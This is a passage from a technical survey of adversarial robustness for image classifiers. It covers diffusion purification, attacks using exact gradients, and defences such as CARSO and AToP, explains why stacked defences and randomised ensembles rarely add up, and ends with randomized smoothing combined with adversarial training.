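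The fourth, ADP, did much better. It adds random noise to the picture, removes it in ten steps with a generative model, and averages the classifier's answers over ten repetitions. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA and reported 69.71% accuracy. Every step has a usable gradient, so Croce and colleagues computed the gradient directly, averaging over 200 random draws. Accuracy fell to 33.7%, which is still far above the undefended classifier's 0% but well below ordinary adversarial training.

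### How diffusion purification works

Diffusion purification develops the same idea with a stronger generative model. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and it can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. A purifier begins with the picture it receives and adds a moderate amount of noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

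The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The purifier then removes the noise one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture, ε̂. The purifier subtracts a little of this estimated noise, rescales the result, and usually adds a small amount of fresh noise z. Here α_t is the factor for step t, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors up to step t. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the cleaned picture.

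The added noise is meant to mask the attack, and the denoiser is then meant to restore only what belongs in a natural picture. If ᾱ_t is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times as large as a change of 8/255, which is 0.06 on this scale.

The noise hides the attack in any single colour value. But an attack is a coordinated pattern over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, while the noise is independent for each value. The whole pattern has a length of about 3.3, and the noise along its direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Removing the attack therefore depends mostly on the denoiser, and an attacker can search for a pattern that the denoiser leaves in place.

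Adding more noise would hide more of the adversarial pattern but also erase details the classifier needs. According to *NADD* (2026), existing diffusion purifiers often keep the noise low to preserve ordinary pictures, which limits their robustness to strong attacks.

### How better attacks changed the results for DiffPure

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022 and reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 70.64% with one ordinary classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, these were about 5 percentage points higher than the accuracies of the best adversarially trained networks of the same sizes that used no extra data.

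The attack behind these figures used only approximate gradients. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, and the standard method stores all the intermediate results, which can exceed a graphics processor's memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, an approximation that needs much less memory. BPDA is no substitute, because it assumes that a small change to the input produces the same small change in the output. A diffusion purifier regenerates much of the image's detail, so that assumption fails and the resulting gradient is inaccurate.

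Lee and Kim (2023) designed a stronger test, which saves memory by computing gradients through a shortened denoising process and averages them over 20 random draws at each of 200 attack steps. *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi, 2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy under this test was 51.13%. DiffAttack, also published in 2023, was also designed to disrupt the intermediate images in the denoising process, and its reported accuracy for DiffPure was 46.88%.

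Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the memory problem with a technique called checkpointing. Their attack saves only the picture and the random noise at each step. It then works backward through the steps, recomputing each one, taking its gradient, and discarding the other values it recomputed. This roughly doubles the running time, but the gradients are exact and the graphics processor's memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

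| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its designers (2022) | Adjoint approximation | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | Through fewer denoising steps | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack (2023) | Approximate, with an extra loss on intermediate pictures | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues (2026) | Exact | 42.75% |

The tests used different samples of images, and Lee and Kim's figure is probably for a larger classifier, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful. Du and colleagues used 510 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Their attack with BPDA left accuracy at 86.08%, more than twice the accuracy with exact gradients.

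Du and colleagues also found that some earlier attacks had looked stronger than they were. A system with a random purifier may classify the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If an attack stops at the first wrong answer and this counts as a success, the total includes some pictures that the system would usually get right. They therefore saved the attacked pictures, ran each through the purifier 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. Measured this way, DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack was 61.57%, not 46.88%.

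Exact gradients lowered other results too. One purifier cleans pictures in 1,500 small steps with an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. Its accuracy fell from a reported 54.90% to 6.08%, though Du and colleagues had to retrain it with a smoother network. DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, fell from 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, in tests on 100 pictures.

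Without a purifier, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as Du's CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 67.73% under AutoAttack. That is 25 points higher than DiffPure with the ordinary classifier. Du and colleagues didn't test DiffPure with an adversarially trained network, so their results don't rule out a gain from combining the two, but they remove the main reason to expect a large one.

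Newer purifiers change the model or the amount of noise. ADBM (2024), for example, trains the diffusion model to turn noised adversarial examples back into the clean originals. Attacks have also diversified. DiffBreak uses a learned measure of visual similarity to limit how different the attacked picture looks, instead of capping the change to each pixel value, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

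Many of the newer defences are as hard to test as DiffPure was. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 diffusion purifiers and marks nine, including ADBM, as likely to run out of memory when an attacker computes gradients.

An attacker may not need those gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples against one fast diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others, from a simple averaging filter to DiffPure and its successors. With a budget of only 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same in every system, but had no access to the purifier under attack.

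Making a purifier more complex doesn't necessarily help either. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on screenshots of web shops that AI agents read. The robustness came from the overall noise level, and estimating from each screenshot where to add noise, or how much, added nothing further. When JPEG compression was the defence and the attacker knew it, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%.

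### CARSO: reconstructing the picture from a robust classifier

CARSO combines purification with adversarial training. Ballarin and colleagues designed its purifier to take an adversarially trained classifier's internal activations as input, rather than the image itself. They reason that an attack starts as a small change and grows as it passes through the network's layers, so the activations across layers should reveal more about the attack than the image does.

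The system runs the picture through the classifier and records signals from many layers. A generative network, the decoder of a variational autoencoder, turns these signals and some random numbers into eight possible versions of the clean picture. The same classifier then labels all eight, and the system combines the results. To train the purifier, Ballarin and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, gave the purifier the signals from a mixture of clean and attacked pictures, and had it reproduce the clean originals.

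| Dataset | Classifier alone, clean | CARSO, clean | Classifier alone, robust | CARSO, robust (claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

If these figures are right, CARSO beats the best adversarially trained network by over 2 points on CIFAR-10, with a much smaller classifier, and by 24 points on CIFAR-100. Ballarin and colleagues evaluated it carefully. They chose a purifier with exact gradients, although a diffusion model would have produced better pictures. They attacked the full system using AutoAttack's setting for randomised defences, with 20 random draws per step, and on CIFAR-10 they also ran Lee and Kim's test, which gave 76.89% accuracy. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy fell below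 chance, as it should.

However, several of their results suggest that the attacks were too weak. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by almost 35 points when the classifier is used alone, but by only 1.4 points when it is part of CARSO. They also tested a version with ordinary classifiers in place of the adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 73.14% and its robust accuracy was 70.70%. It is hard to believe that a system whose classifiers have no robustness of their own would lose less than 3 points under attack.

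Most of the apparent robustness depends on how CARSO combines the eight answers. If reconstruction n gives class c the score l, the system computes

$$P_c=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{n=1}^{8} e^{\,e^{\,l_{n,c}}}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, the class with the largest sum of exponentials wins. When Ballarin and colleagues averaged the scores instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (86.88%), but robust accuracy fell from 76.13% to 0.86%. Averaging the probabilities gave 0.92%.

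CARSO's rule is meant to stop an attacker from controlling the result by fooling just one reconstruction, but it can allow exactly that. Suppose seven reconstructions score the correct class 6 and a wrong class 0, while the eighth scores the correct class 0 and the wrong class 8. Averaging picks the correct class, by 5.25 to 1. CARSO's rule compares sums of exponentials, which are about 2,825 for the correct class and 2,988 for the wrong one, so it picks the wrong class.

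The rule can also hide the gradient. If all eight reconstructions give the correct class a score of 3 and a wrong class a score of 1, the sums are about 161 and 22. The wrong class then gets a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which rounds to zero in the usual single precision. This makes the standard loss flat, even though the classifier's scores are close enough for an attack to make progress. How often this happens depends on the sizes of the scores, and AutoAttack's built-in checks reported no problem. But a hidden gradient would explain the jump from under 1% to 76% better than a real difference between two rules that agree on almost every clean picture.

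An attacker could easily test this by making adversarial examples against the version that averages scores and running them on the version with the exponential rule. Ballarin and colleagues report no such test and ran no gradient-free attack on the full system. No independent re-evaluation of CARSO seems to have been published, so its 76.13% remains untested and is probably a large overestimate.

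### AToP: adversarial training for the purifier

Lin and colleagues apply adversarial training to the purifier instead of the classifier. Their best version adds noise to the picture, blanks out random patches, and has a generative network fill in the gaps. During training, an attack changes the picture to make the classifier fail, and the algorithm updates only the purifier's weights θ_g, using the loss

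$$L(\theta_g)=L_{\text{gen}}(x',\theta_g)+0.1\,L_{\text{cls}}(x',y,\theta_g)$$

The first term rewards realistic pictures that stay close to the original. The second measures the fixed classifier's error on the purified version of the attacked picture x′, whose correct label is y. Training the purifier on attacks should teach it to remove the changes that affect the classifier's output. Nothing in training on clean pictures alone would teach it to do this.

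Adversarial training seems to help a purifier a good deal, at least against AutoAttack with averaging over random draws. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it raised one purifier's robust accuracy under this attack from 59.57% to 72.85%. With a larger classifier, the trained purifier reached 76.37%. A different purifier improved from 44.73% to 59.18%.

The absolute figures are less reliable. In further tests on CIFAR-10, one version of AToP had 70.90% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack and 73.44% under 1,000-step PGD. On Imagenette, the best version had 75.20% under FGSM and 82.03% under 1,000-step PGD. Lower accuracy under a one-step attack than under a longer one is a warning sign of gradient masking. The multi-step attacks also relied on BPDA, which approximates gradients, although an attacker could compute the purifier's gradients directly.

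The gain from training was also smaller in one of the more careful tests. It was under 6 points, from 63.09% to 68.75%, under a 20-step L2 attack that averaged over random draws. The gain had been almost 17 points under AutoAttack, with a smaller L2 budget and a different classifier.

The re-evaluations of DiffPure and other purifiers described above don't include AToP, so its figures still come from its designers' own tests. Such figures can change considerably under a different test. The same team later built a purifier based on a diffusion model, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.12% to 66.41% when the team applied Lee and Kim's test.

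Almost all of AToP's results use ordinary classifiers. Lin and colleagues also put one adversarially trained classifier, a small network on CIFAR-10, behind the purifier, and reported higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy than with an ordinary classifier. This comparison doesn't show how much the purifier adds to a robust classifier. Measuring that would require testing the robust classifier with and without the purifier, using an attack designed for each setup.

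## Why do defences that work separately fail to add up?

Most of the combinations described so far were no more robust than adversarial training alone, even though many of the added layers stop some attacks on their own. Poor design explains some of these results, but others have general causes that would affect well-designed layers too.

### One change can get past several defences

Think of a defence as a flat wall near the original picture. To cross it, the attacker has to move the picture a distance m in a particular direction, which a vector u of length 1 describes. If two defences have directions u₁ and u₂ that differ by an angle θ, the attacker needs one change δ that goes far enough in both:

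$$\delta\cdot u_1 \ge m,\qquad \delta\cdot u_2 \ge m$$

The shortest such change points halfway between the two directions. Moving a distance d along that line brings the picture d cos(θ/2) closer to each wall, so the attacker needs

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{m}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

| Angle between the two directions | Change needed to beat both |
|---|---|
| 0° | m |
| 60° | 1.15m |
| 90° | 1.41m |
| 120° | 2m |
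| 150° | 3.86m |
| 180° | impossible |

If n defences each force the attacker to move a distance m, and these directions are at right angles to each other, the total change has length m√n. Four such defences therefore require only twice the change that one does, and sixteen require four times as much. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so unrelated defences should show roughly this slow growth.

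The gain is even smaller when one defence is much weaker than the other, such as a simple filter in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Suppose a change of m beats the classifier alone and a change of 0.3m beats the filter alone. If the two changes are at right angles, the attacker needs a change of 1.04m to beat both. If they are 60 degrees apart, the filter adds nothing, because the change that beats the classifier already moves the input 0.5m in the filter's direction, which is more than the 0.3m needed.

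Combining two defences brings large gains only if the directions in which an attacker must change a picture to fool each one are nearly opposite, so that progress against one defence undoes progress against the other. Accuracy on ordinary pictures limits how opposed the directions can be. If they were exactly opposite, no picture would be labelled "dog" by both classifiers, but two classifiers that recognise dogs must both give that label to a real picture of a dog. An attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled "dog" therefore never needs a larger change than replacing it with a real picture of a dog.

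These figures assume flat boundaries and the L2 norm. Real networks have curved boundaries, and the L-infinity norm gives different results. If two defences depend on different pixels, the attacker can use the full L-infinity budget on both sets, so beating the second defence requires no larger budget. If both depend on every pixel, two defences at right angles can double the budget needed.

Even if defences failed independently, an attacker could probably still find a way through. Suppose three layers each stop 99% of possible changes, so that one change in a million gets past all three. Moving each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture either up or down by 8/255 gives more than 10⁹²⁴ possible changes, of which more than 10⁹¹⁸ would work. The attacker needs only one of these and can use gradients to help find it.

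For the same reason, low transferability doesn't show that a combination is strong. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) tested three networks that an earlier team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on examples made against the others but failed completely on examples made against itself. If those were the only possible attacks, choosing one of the three at random would give about 58% accuracy. An attack on all three together, with a budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy to 14.88%. The transfer table for detectors from He and colleagues has the same limitation.

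### A network learns only from the attacks it meets

Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst-case loss, but it only sees the loss that its own attack achieves:

$$\underbrace{\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta)}_{\text{worst case}}=\underbrace{L(x+\delta_{\text{attack}})}_{\text{what training reduces}}+\underbrace{\text{gap}}_{\text{what the attack missed}}$$

The network can reduce the middle term by becoming more robust or by making the attack miss more adversarial examples. Networks trained on single-step attacks sometimes only make the attack miss more. An added layer makes this easier if it gives the attack poor gradients or if good gradients take a lot of computation to obtain.

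Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect of poor gradients on a version of the random-transformation barrage in which every transformation has an exact gradient. Its clean accuracy was 87.43%. A 40-step attack with exact gradients lowered this to 26.06%, but the same attack with gradients from imitation networks lowered it only to 65.28%. The second attack reduced accuracy by little more than a third as much, so adversarial training with it would miss many of the examples most important for training. They therefore recommend using only differentiable transformations, to make testing reliable and to allow adversarial training to work.

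Good gradients can also take too much computation. Training with a ten-step attack takes eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. If a defence with a random layer requires a 50-step attack with 20 random draws per step, the total is 1,001, or 91 times as many. Few teams have the compute for that, so they shorten the attack, which widens the gap between it and a full-strength attack. Thermometer encoding and AdvRT were both trained with attacks that were too weak.

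Adding the layer after training avoids the problem, because the network has trained against a strong attack on itself. But it hasn't trained against attacks on the full system, so it can't learn to compensate for any weakness the layer introduces.

Adversarial training would leave a classifier open to some attacks even if it used an ideal attack. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game between two players. They prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best response to the other. Once a classifier has adapted to the best attack against it, a different attack does better. The proof assumes two classes and a small penalty on the attacker for changing pictures. It applies to adversarial training alone as much as to combinations, but it also shows why training one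 component on a fixed set of attacks against another isn't enough.

None of this rules out combining adversarial training with an added layer. Yao and colleagues' system of fixed crops has exact gradients and no randomness, and it seems to have gained a few points.

### Learning to handle a random layer makes it easier to attack

A classifier trained on ordinary pictures usually does badly on randomly distorted ones, so the designer retrains it on distorted pictures. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this retraining removes most of the protection. The goal of retraining is a classifier F that gives the same answer whichever random transformation t the system applies:

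$$F(t(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every picture } x \text{ and every } t$$

They call this property invariance. If it holds for every picture, it holds for attacked pictures too. The attacker can then ignore the transformation and attack the classifier directly, and the full system is exactly as robust as the classifier alone.

To test this, Gao and colleagues used a small version of the barrage on Imagenette, with up to six transformations such as blurring, added noise and a swirl. They ran the same 200-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, before and after retraining the network on transformed pictures. They decided each of the system's answers by majority vote over 500 runs. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. They then replaced the transformations with random noise. When the noise was strong, forcing a particular wrong answer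 was almost impossible before retraining and much easier afterwards.

Many earlier defences weren't random enough to hinder an attacker much. Athalye and colleagues had broken Xie's random resizing with 1,000 steps and 30 random draws per step, or 30,000 gradient computations. Gao and colleagues got the same 100% success rate with 200 steps and one draw per step. A long attack with small steps uses many random draws anyway, so it averages over them without EOT. EOT helped only when the defence added a lot of noise.

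*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also proves the trade-off between robustness and invariance, but only for a simple example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean −1 for one class or +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the number's sign. The attacker can move the number by up to 1, and the defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance 1. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's appendix, and the last is their product.

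| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| With noise | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| With noise, after retraining | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| With noise, retraining and a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The theorem is about the middle column of figures, which rises when the noise is added and falls back as the classifier adapts. It rises because the noise makes the classifier get more clean inputs wrong, and inputs that are already wrong don't count as successful attacks. The noise doesn't improve robust accuracy as usually defined, which is in the last column. That accuracy stays exactly the same only because the budget is 1. The noise would lower it with a smaller budget and raise it with a larger one.

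The experiments used networks without adversarial training. The argument implies that a random layer adds nothing to a robust network, but it doesn't explain why some combinations did worse than the network alone. Retraining can also make the network itself slightly more robust, as it seems to have done with ME-Net.

Random layers hinder an attacker who can't see inside the system and can try only a few inputs. But a blog post by the same team, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, reports no evidence that random pre-processing works against an attacker with full access, except for the provable guarantees of randomized smoothing.

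### Does choosing between classifiers at random help?

Pinot and colleagues give a theoretical argument for randomness. Take any fixed classifier h₁, find the best attack on it, and let h₂ be the classifier that does best against that attack. The system uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. They prove that this mixture always has a lower worst-case risk than h₁ alone, provided that

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1$$

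where λ, between 0 and 1, is the penalty the attacker pays for each picture they change. The risk in the theorem is the attacker's success rate minus these penalties. The theorem also assumes two classes and an attacker who doesn't randomise.

Suppose the penalty λ is 0.1 and the probability α of using h₁ is 0.95. An attack that fools only h₂ works 5% of the time, which is too rarely to justify the penalty. An attack that fools only h₁ used to work every time and now works 95% of the time. The defender gains 5 points on these pictures without creating any new attack worth making. But as the penalty approaches zero, α has to approach 1, and the guaranteed gain disappears. Most robustness tests don't penalise the attacker for a change within the budget.

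*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker randomise as well. It proves that the game then always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. This supports looking for good mixtures, but it doesn't show that a mixture of a few trained networks will be much more robust than the best of them.

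Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then trained a second normally on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. They attacked the mixture by following the gradient of its average loss, which they could compute exactly.

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that this average-loss attack can fail even when an easy attack would succeed. Suppose two classifiers have decision boundaries at right angles, each a distance m from the original picture, and the attacker can move the picture by up to 1.2m. The average gradient points between the two boundaries, so the attack moves only 0.85m towards each and fools neither classifier. Moving m straight towards one boundary would fool that classifier, and so fool the system half the time. They proved that this can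 happen with two-class linear classifiers. They also designed an attack called ARC, which takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps each change only if the system's average accuracy doesn't rise. In the linear case, if every classifier gets the original picture right and an adversarial example exists, ARC always finds one, though not necessarily the worst.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. On CIFAR-10, a small adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 45.66% on its own. The mixture had 61.10% under the average-loss attack but 40.71% under ARC. The mixture was also worse than the single network with four other architectures and on three other datasets. When a test varied how often the system chose each network, the system always did best using only the adversarially trained one.

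A later theorem gives the exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be their failure rates under attack, and let p be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that choosing at random beats both classifiers if and only if

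$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

The best choice is then a fair coin toss, with a failure rate of ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). The theorem applies to any two classifiers and any closed and bounded set of permitted changes, and it assumes that the attacker can't predict the coin. If each classifier fails on 50% of pictures and p is 10%, the coin toss lowers the failure rate to 45%. In practice, p is small because adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers.

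A mixture of two classifiers therefore beats the better one only if the mixture's failure rate is between half the weaker one's rate and the better one's rate. Pinot's second network has no robustness of its own, so its failure rate is 100% and the mixture's robust accuracy can't exceed 50%. The 55% and the 61.10% are both above that limit, so only a weak attack could have produced them.

The same theory limits what non-robust networks can add to today's best classifiers. Bartoldson's classifier fails on about 26% of attacked pictures. To improve on that by choosing among networks at random, a defender would need to add at least three non-robust networks. Even if no single change to a picture could fool any two of the four, the failure rate would be at least 25%.

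Mixing networks that are all adversarially trained works better. Dbouk and Shanbhag raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with ARC, from 48.72% with one network to 52.13% by choosing randomly among four. Four networks trained separately from different starting points already reached 51.43%, so most of the gain came from using several robust networks. Only one network runs on each picture, so classification takes no longer, but the defender has to train and store all four.

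### A fixed rule can often replace the coin

With two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, randomness isn't necessary. If a randomised classifier answers "dog" for the picture x with probability q(x), we can replace it with a fixed rule that answers "dog" whenever q(x) is above some threshold.

Suppose the worst attack on a picture of a dog lowers q from 0.9 to 0.7. The randomised classifier then fails 30% of the time. A fixed rule fails on this picture exactly when its threshold is 0.7 or more, which is the case for 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for every picture of either class. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed rules fail exactly as often as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

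This requires knowing q exactly, which may take many runs of the classifier. It doesn't contradict Pinot's theorem, because with a penalty on attacks, the attacker incurs the same penalty against a fixed or a random rule but is certain of the result only against the fixed one.

The threshold argument doesn't carry over directly to more than two classes. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) instead fixes a set of random draws in advance and has the system take a majority vote over them every time. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomised one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

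Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that designers should avoid randomness where possible when attackers have full access. They report that a randomised defence can be less secure in deployment than its deterministic counterpart, and that removing the randomness makes testing easier without weakening a truly robust defence.

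A randomised defence is easier to beat when the attacker can retry. Suppose a system classifies an attacked picture correctly on 60% of its random draws, the draws are independent, and the attacker needs only one success. A majority vote over many draws would be correct almost every time. If the system instead used one draw per submission, an attacker who submitted the picture five times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If only 40% of the draws were correct, the vote would almost always fail, and the single-draw version would be safer against an attacker with one try.

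### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than robust classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a classifier can also reject pictures, and call it robust on a picture at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Anyone who has such a classifier can build one that never rejects and is robust on the same pictures at distance ε/2.

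The new classifier first runs the detector on the picture. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any picture that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved the original picture x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search around x̂ must find at least one acceptable picture, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

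$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance ε and hasn't rejected x′, so its label for x′ must be correct. For instance, with ε = 8/255, an attacker might raise a colour value from 120 to 124. The search then covers 120 to 128, which is within the range where the detector is reliable. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

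Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can become a detector robust at ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently classified picture within ε/2. This detector also rejects some clean pictures, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the original classifier's robust accuracy.

Both constructions need a search that is impractical for deep networks, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector where no equally fast classifier exists. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because a lack of training data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power did, and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches measured in the usual way, by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because it requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and this measure doesn't satisfy it.

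The result gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr compared the claimed robustness of 14 published detectors with that of the best classifiers at half the distance, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 75% for L2 changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. The claim for feature squeezing implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance where the best known classifier reached 54%. Most of these claims came from tests against static attackers.

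Results for certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proved, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Rejecting inputs when the classifier is unsure can still help a combined system. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so a good detector at 8/255 could plausibly have approached 79%. That would be a real gain, but much smaller than most detector papers had claimed.

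### What a successful combination would need

A combination is most likely to work if its components are about equally robust and a change that fools one makes another harder to fool.

If the network trains with the added layer, the layer needs exact gradients that take little time to compute. One way to check this is to test whether a short attack like the one used in training does nearly as much damage as a much longer one. A random layer should still help after the network has learned to classify transformed pictures accurately, and it should beat a fixed version that takes a majority vote.

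A system that can reject images should beat the best classifier at the same perturbation budget. If it also beats the best classifier tested at half that budget, the attack used to test the system was probably too weak.

Gao and colleagues suggest dividing a task into parts that rely on separate information, such as different frequency bands in speech or different kinds of sensor, so that an attacker would have to fool each part separately. If the attacker must split one L2 budget among n equally strong parts, the change needed grows by a factor of at most √n when the directions are at right angles. If an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, however, the attacker can use the full budget on every part, and dividing the task doesn't help unless the attacker can't reach some of the parts.

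## Which combinations do help?

The additions that help adversarial training most either give the network better data to learn from or provide something adversarial training lacks, such as a proof of robustness, higher clean accuracy or the option of refusing to answer. They don't try to stop the same attacks a second time. The two best-supported gains come from randomized smoothing and extra training data. These gains are also the easiest to verify, because neither depends on attacks failing against a new layer.

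### Adversarial training with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one, g, which takes a vote of f's answers on many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g's answer stays the same for every change whose L2 length is below

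$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the usual procedure runs f on up to 100,000 noisy copies and uses a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ even if every copy gets the same answer. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that g classifies correctly with R at least that large.

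The proof works for any f, but the radius is large only if f gives the same answer on nearly all noisy copies. Cohen's team therefore trained f on noisy pictures. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained it on adversarial examples made against g. Their attack looks for a picture x′ within an L2 budget that maximises

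$$-\log\frac{P_y(x'+\eta_1)+\dots+P_y(x'+\eta_m)}{m}$$

where P_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y, and η₁ to η_m are samples of noise. The training algorithm then adds noise to x′ and updates f on the result.

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and one possible change gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.0001 on the other, an average of 0.45. A second change gives it 0.4 on both. The second change is the better attack on g, and the formula scores it higher, at 0.92 against 0.80. An attack that averages the logarithms instead would score the first change higher, at 4.66 against 0.92, because one probability near zero is enough to produce a high score. Cohen's team had tried an attack of that kind and found it ineffective.

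| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, by L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noisy pictures | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| The same, with pre-training and unlabelled data | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on its outputs | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
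| The same denoiser, with adversarial training | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 12 to 16 points at these radii. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of Salman's classifiers is higher than the accuracy of Cohen's classifiers under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so better attacks couldn't reverse the order, which is true of few other gains in this field.

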